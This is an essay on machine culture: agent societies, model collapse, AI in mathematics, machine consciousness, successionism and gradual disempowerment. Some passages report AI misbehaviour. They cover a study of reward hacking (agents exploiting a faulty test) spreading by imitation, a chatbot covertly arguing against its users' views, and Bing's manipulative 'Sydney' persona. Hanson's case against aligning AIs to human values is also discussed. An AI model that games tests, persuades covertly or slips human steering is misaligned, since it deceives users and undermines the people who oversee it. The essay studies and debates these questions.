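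The agents in the token market never learned what they were paying for, or that they could go bankrupt. One that used 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and was bankrupt by its fifth round. Terse agents lasted longer and left more descendants, but they got most answers wrong, because Claude multiplies large numbers much better when it writes out its working. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

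These markets have retention and selection, and nobody picks the winners by hand. But the agents don't learn from one another, because they only receive instructions that Claude has rewritten. People also set the prices. In an actual economy, many buyers would set them, and the market could produce inaccurate arithmetic even if none of them wanted it.

Agents can also choose their own norms. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated fishery in which agents see how some of their peers have fared, can pay to punish one another, and vote each round on a rule about how much to catch. Every agent receives the winning rule word for word, and it stays unchanged until the next vote. The agents receive no formula linking their catch to their long-run wealth. Language models differed systematically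 in how well they sustained cooperation, so a group's apparent norms may partly reflect the model behind its agents.

Learners who copy whatever scores well can also learn to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studies agents that write code for a task with a faulty test. A shared record labels any code that passes as accepted, so an agent that exploits the fault looks successful to its teammates. The experiments place a single cheater in networks of up to 256 agents, and in some versions honest agents post warnings. Some agents are also shown the same cheat without being told that a teammate used it, which helps to separate imitation from simply learning that the cheat exists. Among people, gossip and reputation partly serve the same purpose as those warnings.

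### Do models decay when they learn from one another?

Agents that pass notes leave the underlying model unchanged. In a longer-lived machine culture, new models would probably also learn from text that older ones wrote. This can lead to what Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call model collapse. The newer models first lose the rare things in the original data, and later produce text with little variety and little resemblance to that data.

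Suppose a collection of 100 recipes includes one for nettle soup. A model learns the collection perfectly, so it writes nettle soup 1% of the time, and it produces 100 recipes for the next model to learn from. The chance that none of them is nettle soup is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If that happens, the next model isn't trained on the recipe and can't pass it on. If the recipe survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. It has a more than 80% chance of disappearing within ten generations and a 99% chance of disappearing eventually. In the remaining 1% of cases, the collection ends up containing only nettle soup.

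In this example, the recipe disappears by chance, much as a rare surname can die out in a village, even though no model makes a mistake. Real models also introduce errors. Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on text from the one before. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued writing about architecture, but the fifth-generation model wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers mixed a random tenth of the original articles into each round of training, the models got only slightly worse.

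Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers rarely throw old data away. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the earlier ones, the models deteriorated, and one began to write non-words such as "possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the earlier ones, including the originals, the models did not deteriorate.

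They also proved a version of this for a simple statistical model that fits straight-line relationships. If each generation learns only from the last one's output, its errors add up in full. If the data accumulate, the output of generation i makes up only about 1/i of the pile when it arrives, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations there are. There is also a case in between, where developers discard the original data but generate a larger set each time, so the contributions shrink only to 1/i. Taking the first generation's error as 1, the totals are roughly:

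| Generations | Replace the data | Replace it with ever larger sets | Accumulate the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

In the recipe example, accumulation means the original page with nettle soup stays in every training set. The recipe may become rarer, but it can't disappear from the data, though a model can still fail to learn it. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with pictures of faces, the models trained on accumulated data kept generating both men and women but stopped generating faces with glasses.

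Later work has narrowed the disagreement without ending it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that models must collapse if synthetic data completely replace real data, and adds that keeping even 1% real data changes this result. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These results are compatible because a model's errors can stay within limits and still stop shrinking when it gets more data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated real and synthetic data ends up worse than one trained only on real data. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some researchers think that accumulation only delays collapse, and that models may need fresh real data in every generation.

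Selection is another defence. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026), which studies networks of models that train on each other, finds that real data keep them stable. It also reviews evidence that filtering helps, whether people, a reward model or a separate checking model selects the outputs for the next round. Zhuang's unanimous vote is a filter of this kind. A filter can keep bad recipes out of the collection, but it can't restore a good one that has vanished, which somebody would have to invent again.

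Model collapse is therefore a serious obstacle to a machine culture that learns only from its own output, but it doesn't prove that a machine culture would always need people. "Real data" in these theorems means information from outside the loop, and a thermometer or a proof checker can supply some of that. Even the original children's stories in the experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not from people.

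### How much of it comes from human text?

Nearly all the content of these machine cultures is borrowed from human culture. The agents in *TerraLingua* didn't invent the manifesto or the chain of command, since the model they ran on was trained on text about both. Their peaceful behavior is probably borrowed as well. Theft and violence were rare, which *TerraLingua* attributes to developers training language models to be cooperative. The researchers gave the agents personality traits such as dominance to counteract this training.

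Jones and Hauert tried to separate new terms from borrowed ones by excluding any term that appeared in more than one run, because it might come from the models' training. The remaining terms still include "Cathedral", "Latin", "Earth" and "semiprime". A word that appears in only one run is not one the models routinely produce, but the agents didn't necessarily invent it. Coinages such as "Ghost-Orchard" and "Aura-Polis" are more likely to be inventions, though they too consist of human words. The agents' contribution was to combine such material and keep it in use far longer than any single agent or entry lasted.

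Human children also begin with borrowed words and stories, so a culture that starts by borrowing might still become independent. It matters more whether the agents can add knowledge they couldn't have read anywhere. Liu's games give the best evidence that they can. The rules and names were new, so the agents had to discover the rules by playing, and they passed on some of what they found. But the agents had learned from people how to reason and write notes, and Liu had designed the games.

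A stricter test would be to train each new generation of models only on what earlier agents had written and observed, with no human text after the start, and see whether performance kept rising. Agents working in mathematics would have the best chance, because a proof checker can reject mistakes without human help. Agents would have much less feedback to learn from if they tried to maintain a language, a cuisine or a sense of humour, because the people who use it decide what is right.

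## What would be lost if machines carried culture on without people?

Mathematics is probably the part of culture that machines could most easily continue without people, and mathematicians have thought hard about what that would leave out. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration, which one of them, Terence Tao, posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and think AI companies are harming mathematics by pursuing the proxy.

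The medallists were complaining about companies, and they say AI could also help people understand mathematics. But if their reasoning is right, machines that kept proving theorems after people had stopped would preserve less of mathematics than their output suggested. Other objections apply to all of culture. The machines might feel nothing, and then nobody would enjoy the songs and proofs they produced. People may also want their own way of life to continue even if it isn't the best one possible, and hardly anyone has asked them what they want.

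### From a proof to a textbook

The medallists say that after somebody solved a famous problem, other mathematicians would discuss the proof, give talks about it and simplify it until it fitted into a textbook that a student could follow. Decades or centuries later, some of the ideas became tools that everybody uses. People could rarely solve a famous problem without a new idea, so a solution was a good sign that there was one. Now a company can rush to announce a solution and move on to the next problem. The medallists write that AI's ideas "would never become fully alive" without mathematicians willing to look after them.

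This is close to being true by definition, since a proof that nobody has read isn't yet part of human culture. The idea is also older than language models. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that "what we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026). Peter Scholze, one of the 25, described the goal of research in the same way to Leiden University (2026).

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign, gives a good example from his childhood in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026). When he was about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that two positive whole cubes never add up to another cube. As he reconstructs it, he wrote down the gaps between successive cubes, and then the gaps between those gaps:

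- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- gaps: 7, 19, 37, 61
- gaps between the gaps: 12, 18, 24
- and once more: 6, 6

Taking differences between successive fourth powers, then differences of those differences, and so on, eventually gives a row of 24s. For nth powers, it gives a row of n! (1 × 2 × … × n). None of this brought him closer to proving Fermat's theorem, but when he later studied difference sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise. If a machine had printed out a proof of the theorem, it would have answered his question, but he would not have made the discovery.

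Gowers refused to sign because he thinks mathematicians have different goals. Some solve problems mainly in order to understand mathematics, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding mainly so that they can solve problems. AI can threaten the second group more directly. A mathematician may get all the understanding they wanted from a good explanation of a machine's proof, but they have still lost the chance to find the proof themselves.

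People can keep doing something that machines do better. They still play chess, even though chess programs beat every grandmaster. Mathematicians are in a weaker position, because universities pay them largely for new results and few people would pay to watch them work.

Mathematicians may also stop telling each other what they are working on. Willison (2026) reproduces a warning from Tao that even a rumour about someone's research can now set off a massive AI effort to solve the problem first. Tao fears that researchers will therefore keep promising ideas to themselves. If most inventions come from combining ideas already in circulation, as Muthukrishna and Henrich argue, this secrecy would slow human mathematics long before machines could do without it. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only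 months earlier. In the week of the declaration, other leading mathematicians launched an Association for Human Mathematics.

### Twenty minutes on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to ensure that authors understand the papers they submit. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI makes it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Every paper submitted for the 2027 conference therefore needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the main ideas. Authors may use AI for the research and the slides, but a person has to give the talk. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, regardless of the paper's technical merits.

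The rule applies regardless of who made the discovery, so a proof that came entirely from a machine can qualify as long as somebody has learned it well enough to teach it to others. People also had to learn from a machine in the network game that Brinkmann and colleagues ran, where they watched its moves and then played without it.

A video is a fairly weak test of whether people understand their own paper. An author could rehearse a script that a chatbot wrote, and reviewers can't interrupt with questions and don't even have to watch. STOC calls its policies experiments, and a short live interview would probably catch more people who don't understand their paper, though it would take more of the reviewers' time.

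That time is already short. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, but it lists 1,665. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last almost 700 hours. Even if only one of the 99 programme committee members watched each video, that would be about seven hours per member. If submissions doubled every year, each member's share would reach 56 hours after three more years. People can't learn proofs much faster than they did before, even though machines can produce them faster every year.

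### Whose name goes on the paper?

A paper's named authors get credit for it and are answerable for its mistakes. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and responsible for the submission. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) explains that most publishers have a similar rule because they follow an ethics committee which holds that AI tools can't take responsibility. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) also rejects the word "scientist" for AI agents and argues that the people who use them must supervise them, disclose what they did and answer questions about the results. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, calls on mathematicians to refuse authorship to AI systems, according to The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians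 just issued a formal declaration*.

AI companies have made their own choices about authorship. The original paper on the unit distance problem has a single author, "OpenAI". When a blogger named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked its proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result. Quanta Magazine reported in "What does authorship mean in the age of AI?" (November 2026) that Anthropic names its model Claude as an author.

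Putting a company's name on the paper fits the view that AI is a tool, while putting Claude's name on it fits the view that AI is a new member of the profession. Neither choice is much evidence about what the models are, since both companies also have something to advertise.

The argument from responsibility is a good reason to keep a human name on every paper, because readers need someone who can answer for it. But it doesn't show that the machine did no mathematics. Srinivasa Ramanujan died in 1920 and can't answer for anything in his notebooks, yet he is still credited with the theorems.

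### Could machines understand too?

People can learn a great deal from results that come without explanations, which also gives some reason for hope. Ramanujan's notebooks contain several thousand results and hardly any proofs, and later mathematicians spent decades working out why the results were true.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects something similar with AI. He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what a machine has produced, but that this is also true of some human work. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it.

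In the other response, Levent Doğan of LMU Munich agrees that mathematics is about understanding but asks why AI would become extremely good at proving theorems without ever understanding them. He also finds it strange for universities to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it so efficiently.

Doğan's question is hard for the medallists to answer. A person who understands a proof can say why it works, adapt it to another problem, and see what to ask next. Machines already have some of these abilities. OpenAI's model, for example, reused Roman Sauer's trick. METR's results suggest that models are worse at choosing what is worth asking, at least outside mathematics. But that could change within a year or two, and machines with all of these abilities would carry on the practice of mathematics as well as its results.

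The medallists could reply that they meant human understanding, as Thurston did. Nguyen compares mathematics to finding a ship's longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now done with GPS, and notes that nobody mourns the change. But sailors wanted to know their position, which GPS gives them, so the comparison works less well for someone who wanted to know why a theorem is true.

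András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, wants to keep people's ability to understand and explore mathematics but sees no point in keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he admits that he fears for his job like everyone else, and says that many recent statements confuse this fear with the purpose of research. For him, the goal is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. That goal is sensible for mathematicians who work alongside AI, but it would be out of reach if machines carried on alone, because there would be no public left.

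So far, people are changing how they do mathematics without giving it up. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of new papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, but only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. By late November, about half disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine.

### A Disneyland without children

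In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future civilisation full of technological wonders in which nobody is conscious. He called it a "Disneyland without children". Machines there might write and review symphonies, but none of them would consciously hear anything.

At first, nothing in the culture itself would show whether the machines felt anything. Machines that had learned from human writing would go on producing poems about joy and grief, because the poems they learned from are full of both. Blackmore's test for a third replicator would also give the same answer whether or not the machines had feelings. Over time, though, the music might well become strange to human ears, because people keep the songs they enjoy, and machines without enjoyment would have to select songs by some other standard.

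Philosophers have disagreed about whether anything could be good in a world that no one experiences. In *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore asked readers to compare a beautiful planet with a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see. He thought it better that the beautiful one exist. Henry Sidgwick had held that beauty is worth pursuing only if some conscious being can enjoy it, and Moore later came to think that nothing is good in itself without some feeling. Someone who accepts Moore's earlier view can hold that a world of unheard symphonies is better than bare rock, but would find it much harder to argue that it is better than a world where someone hears them.

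People who look forward to machine heirs therefore need to say whether the heirs will feel anything. *Unpicking Extinction* quotes a critic who says that, to give a substantive answer, the effective accelerationist Beff Jezos would have to predict that AIs built to almost any design will "experience consciously" and care about other minds for their own sake, but neither prediction follows from a theory about entropy.

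Nobody knows whether any present AI has experiences, partly because scientists don't agree on what makes a brain conscious. In 2025 *Nature* published a large experiment that tested two leading theories, after supporters of both had agreed on what each theory predicted. Under global workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely to its other systems. Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly the physical parts of a system affect one another. Researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures, and the results contradicted important predictions of both theories.

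If a workspace is enough for consciousness, engineers could build a conscious AI by giving it the right design, and may already have built something close. If integrated information theory is right, an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever software it runs. Other scientists, such as Anil Seth, suspect that consciousness depends on being alive. Building better language models won't settle which view is correct.

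Asking models whether they have feelings doesn't help much either. A model trained on human writing would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any, and developers then train it further on how to answer such questions. But experiments can check a model's reports against what is happening inside it. In 2025, Anthropic added the internal pattern for a concept, such as an ocean, to a model's activity and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model of the time named the concept about one time in five. Some models can therefore report on their own internal states, though unreliably. This doesn't show that they have feelings, since a thermostat with a display also reports its state, and few people think it feels anything.

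If AIs do have experiences, their interests count. It might then be seriously wrong to end a happy machine's existence or to run millions of miserable ones. But like Sutton's AI citizens, they would still have no right to replace anyone. It's also unclear how to count them. If every running copy of a model counted as much as a person, a company with enough chips could quickly create a population larger than humanity.

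As long as nobody knows whether AIs are conscious, one mistake would be easier to correct than the other. If people refused to give way to AIs and later found out that AIs were conscious, people could treat them better and share more with them, although some AIs might already have suffered badly. If people gave way and the AIs felt nothing, nobody would be left to discover the mistake. This is a reason to wait, and the risk of suffering is a reason to treat AIs decently in the meantime.

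### An old eraser

Suppose that the machines understand mathematics perfectly and enjoy it more than people ever did. Somebody could still object to being replaced by them. The argument goes like this:

1. People may reasonably care about particular people and ways of life without showing that nothing better could replace them.
2. Nobody may take such things from people for good unless they agree to it.
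3. Most people have not agreed to let machines replace them, and hardly anybody has asked.
4. So nobody may bring about such a replacement now, even if the machines would be better.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended something like the first premise in his 2011 essay "Rescuing Conservatism". He had kept the same eraser since he became a lecturer in the 1960s, and he didn't want to exchange it for a new one that worked just as well. Cohen argued that it is reasonable to keep a valuable thing even when something more valuable could replace it. Most parents would not trade their child for a cleverer and happier one. *Why I am not a successionist* rests on a similar preference for the writer's own kind and doesn't offer a general theory of value that ranks humans highest.

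Bernard Williams went further in "The Human Prejudice", published after his death. He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. Williams thought that anyone tempted to join the aliens after hearing their case would have misunderstood the situation, and that the only question left was which side to be on.

Partiality toward their own kind can justify people in refusing to be replaced, but it can't justify cruelty to conscious machines, just as a mother's greater love for her own daughter doesn't entitle her to hurt anyone else's. This limit matters because appeals to one's own kind have a terrible history, including their use by racists. Conscious machines could be just as justified in preferring their own kind. Two groups that each prefer themselves will need a way to share the world, and it would be wise to work one out before building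 such machines.

People can also lose a way of life without anybody dying. *Varieties of Doom* separates several losses that people tend to lump together as AI doom, arguing that they differ morally. The mildest is the feeling that the social world is ending. A songwriter whose friends all listen to music a machine makes for them might feel this, even if she were still free to write songs.

Consent is harder to apply to the loss of a language, because languages often die without anyone deciding that they should. Parents bring up their children in a more widely spoken language because it will help them find work, and two generations later the only fluent speakers are old. Each family agreed only to its own step, not to the death of the language. Culture could pass to machines in the same way, through millions of sensible decisions to let an AI do something. Deliberately handing control to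 AI is very unpopular, but few of the people who dislike the idea have stopped using chatbots. The argument from consent is therefore strongest against a group that sets out to replace humanity, and much weaker against a gradual change that everyone takes part in.

### What would a Roman say?

Every generation has disliked some of what its heirs did. A Roman senator would have been appalled that his descendants abandoned his gods and came to regard slavery as a crime. They were right about slavery, and it is good that he could not stop them. On this view, people who object to machine heirs are making the same mistake as the senator.

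The comparison is a good answer to the claim that present values are the best possible. It is a weaker answer to partiality, which doesn't depend on that claim. The senator's family also continued. Each generation grew up among its parents, argued with them and kept much of what they taught. The people who changed Roman customs were mostly the ones who had to live with the changes. If machines replaced people altogether, no people would be left who could come to like the result.

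Still, the senator's case shows that consent can't mean a right to stop all change. Nobody asked him about Christianity, and he could hardly claim that somebody should have. A more modest principle is that the living may refuse to be pushed aside but may not dictate what their successors believe. This would rule out replacing people against their will, but it would allow a slow change over many generations that left their descendants very unlike them, which some people would find nearly as bad.

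### Heirs made out of people

Such a change might turn people themselves into something else. The statistician Olle Häggström and Vox's Sigal Samuel have both written about "AI successionism". Torres thinks the term distracts readers from the many people in Silicon Valley who want transformed humans to replace our species.

Torres describes a two-step plan to create or become a new posthuman species and then let it replace humanity. Some people accept only the first step and expect posthumans and ordinary humans to live side by side. Torres finds this "totally implausible" because posthumans would run everything and ordinary people would use up resources the posthumans wanted.

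Torres's examples include Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has argued that people can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and who signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for digital copying. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that digital copies of human minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", though he adds that this carries risks. Neither remark expresses a wish for ordinary humans to die out, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say so in public. Torres's case rests on a forecast of what posthumans would do. It is reasonable but far from certain, since some of the foragers in Hanson's example survived the spread of farming.

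Transformed humans would escape some of the objections to AI heirs. A mathematician who had moved her mind into a computer would presumably still remember her theorems and why they were true, and her friends might still think of her as one of their own. But if digital minds can't have experiences, the copy would have none. It would still tell everyone that the move had gone well, because it would have her memories and her way of talking.

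She could at least decide for herself, which nobody can do when a company builds a machine to replace everyone. Her neighbours would have a real choice too, but only if those who chose not to change could still find work, afford a home and bring up children in a world run by people who had changed.

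## Should machine culture evolve freely or be held to human values?

Machines already change human culture without replacing people or turning them into something else. Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "machine culture" for culture that machines mediate or generate. Robin Hanson would like AIs to develop their own norms and compete with one another, because he thinks human norms are getting worse at sustaining the societies that hold them. Others would hold AIs to human values. They think culture has served people partly because it couldn't survive without them.

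### What machines already change

An early version of the image generator DALL·E could draw an avocado-shaped armchair. In Brinkmann and colleagues' proposed framework, pictures like this add variation to human culture, though both concepts came from people. AlphaGo's contribution was stranger, since by its own estimate a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol. Professional players had barely improved since 1950, but they got better soon after AlphaGo won. They also began adding variants of their own, including some moves that resembled neither earlier human play nor AlphaGo's.

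Machines affect selection mainly through recommender systems. If two users like the same films, the system may suggest to one a book the other enjoyed. It may also suggest whom to follow, date or work with, which changes who learns from whom. People also select among machines. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) propose studying the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots as a form of cultural selection on AI. They also point out that even simple machines can affect a group. In one experiment, a few bots that behaved randomly made people in a network significantly better at coordinating.

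Chatbots affect cultural transmission by answering questions that people used to put to a teacher, a friend or a book. They can also promote opinions, with or without telling the user. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). A chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

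The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, so its users may have seen far fewer arguments than people in the open conversation. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that people resist hidden persuasion better than open persuasion. A one-point shift could also decide a close election if a popular chatbot pushed all its users the same way. Still, the result is evidence against the fear that chatbots can covertly transform people's politics in a couple of months. It doesn't show how they could affect norms that people absorb slowly over decades, such as when to marry or what counts as success.

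### Why Hanson wants AIs to compete

Hanson worries about norms like these. A household can try a new kind of phone by itself, and the neighbours will copy it if it works, but a couple can't try a new marriage custom alone because a custom needs a community that honours it. Bad marriage customs therefore tend to disappear only when whole communities shrink, fail or join others. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson compares such norms to features that all members of a species share, which improve mainly when one species replaces another.

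Hanson thinks this process has largely stopped working. Compared with a few centuries ago, norms change faster inside each culture, the world's cultures are more alike, and few of them collapse when their norms are bad. He calls the result cultural drift, meaning that norms move away from what would sustain a society and nothing pulls them back. Biologists use "drift" differently, for change by pure chance.

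The Price equation makes the argument more exact. Let z measure how well a culture's norms sustain it. In a simple case,

average change in z per generation = sV − d

V is the variance of z among cultures, and s is how strongly z affects a culture's share of the next generation. The loss d is the average fall in z as norms change within each culture. With invented values of s = 0.5, V = 4 and d = 1, norms improve by 1 per generation. If s and V both halve and d doubles, norms get worse by 1.5 per generation. Because s and V are multiplied together, a moderate fall in both can be enough to turn improvement into decline.

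Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. He expects the world's population to shrink and innovation to stop as a result, and estimates that humanity has a bit over half a century's worth of progress left at earlier rates. He admits that the drift, though plausible, is "not obviously" real. Contraception, longer schooling and the cost of housing may explain much of the fall in birth rates, and many people are glad to have smaller families. Selection hasn't stopped either. The Amish, a religious group in North America, number about 400,000 and double roughly every twenty years. At that rate they would reach 300 million in about 190 years. This fits Hanson's belief that innovation might stop for a few centuries, but it doesn't suggest that human culture has permanently lost its ability to correct itself.

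AI could fix the problem sooner, in his view. His reasoning, which also covers computer copies of human brains, is roughly this:

1. Companies could make digital minds much faster than the economy can grow.
2. If the law allows this, the minds' wages will fall to what they need to keep running.
3. Groups of digital minds with bad norms will then fail, as poor human societies did several centuries ago.
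4. Different groups will handle the change from biological to digital life differently, which adds variety.
5. Norms will drift inside these groups at about the rate they would among people, relative to the speed of everything else.
6. Selection could therefore outpace drift again.

The step about variety is the weakest. Hanson himself says that cheap communication and closer economic ties would push digital minds towards a single world culture. If millions of them were copies of a few models, they would also start out more alike than any human population, and V would be small however harsh the competition.

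In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson describes two ways people might stop AIs from developing norms tested by competition. If people loved AIs too much, they would give them rights and protect them from the market, as they protect human workers. If they feared AIs too much, they would legally require alignment, which Hanson calls "slaving AI to human culture". He hopes for something in between, where people see AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic" and let capitalism shape them.

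Hanson considers continued drift a neglected downside of AI safety work, and he thinks forced alignment could end badly for people if the AIs eventually revolted. He would accept AI values changing as much as people's values would have changed without AI, even if the changes came much sooner. His position rests partly on his view that AIs are our descendants. Someone who doesn't share that view could agree that AI societies would have vigorous norms and still ask how that would help human societies, whose own norms would keep drifting.

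Hanson's remedy also relies on hardship. He writes that digital minds could succumb to "poverty, disease, and war". One reader asked whether these, especially disease, would be easy to prevent in a virtual world. Perhaps they would, but protecting the weakest groups would also weaken the selection that Hanson is counting on. He is proposing to repair culture by letting large numbers of digital minds live at subsistence and fail. Their hardship matters much less if they can't suffer, but then the survival of their societies also matters much less.

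### Adaptive for whom?

Another reader, commenting on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, objected that Hanson uses "adaptive" in several senses. It can mean that a culture is good at spreading itself, or that it helps its members have surviving children. It can also mean that an AI is good at making a profit, so that its owner runs more copies of it, or that an AI is good for human culture in either of the first two senses. Something adaptive in one sense is often not adaptive in another. The reader noted that capitalist societies have very low birth rates, and asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation was to "cut us out of the loop altogether".

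A company that sells AI companions might earn the most from the version that keeps lonely customers talking longest. It would then run more copies of that version and train the next one on its conversations. If customers saw less of other people and had fewer children as a result, the companion's habits would be adaptive in the market but maladaptive for the customers, by the standard Hanson uses when he worries about fertility. Competition had a similar effect in a simulated market that charged AI agents for every token, where it favoured short answers that were mostly false.

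Hanson could reply that businesses must please their customers, so competition will usually produce AIs that people find useful. Competition has worked tolerably well for goods such as coffee and shoes, but customers can influence what businesses make only while they have money to spend. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and that workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century. If AIs did most of the work, that money would no longer go mainly to workers. AI firms might then sell more to one another, and norms that suited those trades would spread whether or not they suited people.

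### When an idea no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most careful case against letting AI culture evolve freely. It starts from much the same theory as Hanson's. Some cultural variants, such as recipes and ways of settling quarrels, spread because they help the people who hold them. Others spread by force or by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now, both kinds have needed people to carry them, so a variant that ruined its community usually vanished when that community lost out to others. This limited how harmful culture could get.

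Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensible diet, variant A, passes from each follower to an average of 1.0 people per generation and does them no harm. An extreme diet, variant B, has tireless promoters, so it passes to 1.2 people, but only 0.7 of them survive in good enough health to promote it in turn. B then grows by a factor of

1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84

per generation, which means it shrinks, while A holds steady. Now let chatbots and automated accounts promote the extreme diet as well. They don't eat, so it can't harm them. If a share m of B's new carriers are machines, its growth factor becomes

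1.2 × (0.7 + 0.3m)

This exceeds 1 once machines make up more than about 44% of the new carriers.

| Machines among B's new carriers | Growth factor per generation | Carriers after ten generations, from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.84 | 175 |
| 25% | 0.93 | 484 |
| 50% | 1.02 | 1,219 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 6,192 |

The middle of the table is the most worrying for people. At 50%, the diet still ruins the health of 30% of its new human followers in each generation, but it no longer dies out, because the machines keep recruiting replacements. If machines were its only carriers, the diet itself would hurt nobody, and any danger would come from what the machines did because of it.

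The old limit was never very protective. Smoking kills about half of lifelong smokers, but it spread around the world because most of them have decades to pass on the habit first. Footbinding crippled Chinese girls for centuries without destroying the society that practised it. Kulveit and colleagues call the protection "far from perfect", and it worked best against variants that destroyed their carriers quickly. Machines could also preserve good variants that have too few human carriers, such as a dying language or a craft that nobody has time to learn. People would mainly lose their protection against the worst cases, and the two-variant example can't show how common those would be.

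Kulveit and colleagues think that AI would also change which variants do well, favouring those that AIs easily understand and pass on. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the posts and articles became training text for later models. Other companies' models can now take on a Sydney-like character after a few lines of prompting. People did much of the spreading, because they found Sydney funny or alarming, so *Memetic Capture* overstates the case when it describes Sydney as a strain that the AI training loop itself propagated without people. Sydney is better evidence that a variant can persist partly in people and partly in machines.

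*Gradual Disempowerment* considers both disaster and a milder outcome, in which human culture flourishes but loses its influence. It compares this outcome to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America, many of whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Human novelists might do equally well even if most stories came from AI and most readers were AIs. Kulveit and colleagues say this is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but people would be far less able to steer how culture developed.

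They also explain why people might not stop the process even if they disliked it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that needs their work. Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. They argue from incentives and give no measured rate or date. The argument is strongest where competition is intense, and weaker where people would pay extra for a human, as many might for a priest or a midwife.

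Hanson and Kulveit's group both accept that selection on whole communities favours norms that help their carriers survive. Hanson would use this selection to produce norms that work for societies of digital minds. Kulveit and his colleagues reply, in effect, that it benefits whoever carries the norms, and that it has benefited people only because people were the carriers.

### Would people notice the loss?

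People who lose their jobs know it, but *Memetic Capture* argues that a loss of influence over culture is hard to notice because culture shapes what people want. AI can displace people as makers of songs and stories, as editors who decide what others see, and as friends and teachers who help others work out what they believe. If people's tastes and values changed along the way, they might feel they were getting what they wanted.

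That could well happen, but the argument is hard to test because it treats complaints about AI culture as evidence of loss and contentment with it as possible evidence of greater loss. The same reasoning would condemn almost any change that later generations came to like, including the end of slavery. A fair test needs some sign of capture other than contentment, such as people dropping their new tastes after a few months without AI. Covert persuasion had a weak effect in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, which is mildly reassuring, though the experiment concerned a single opinion and lasted only eight weeks.

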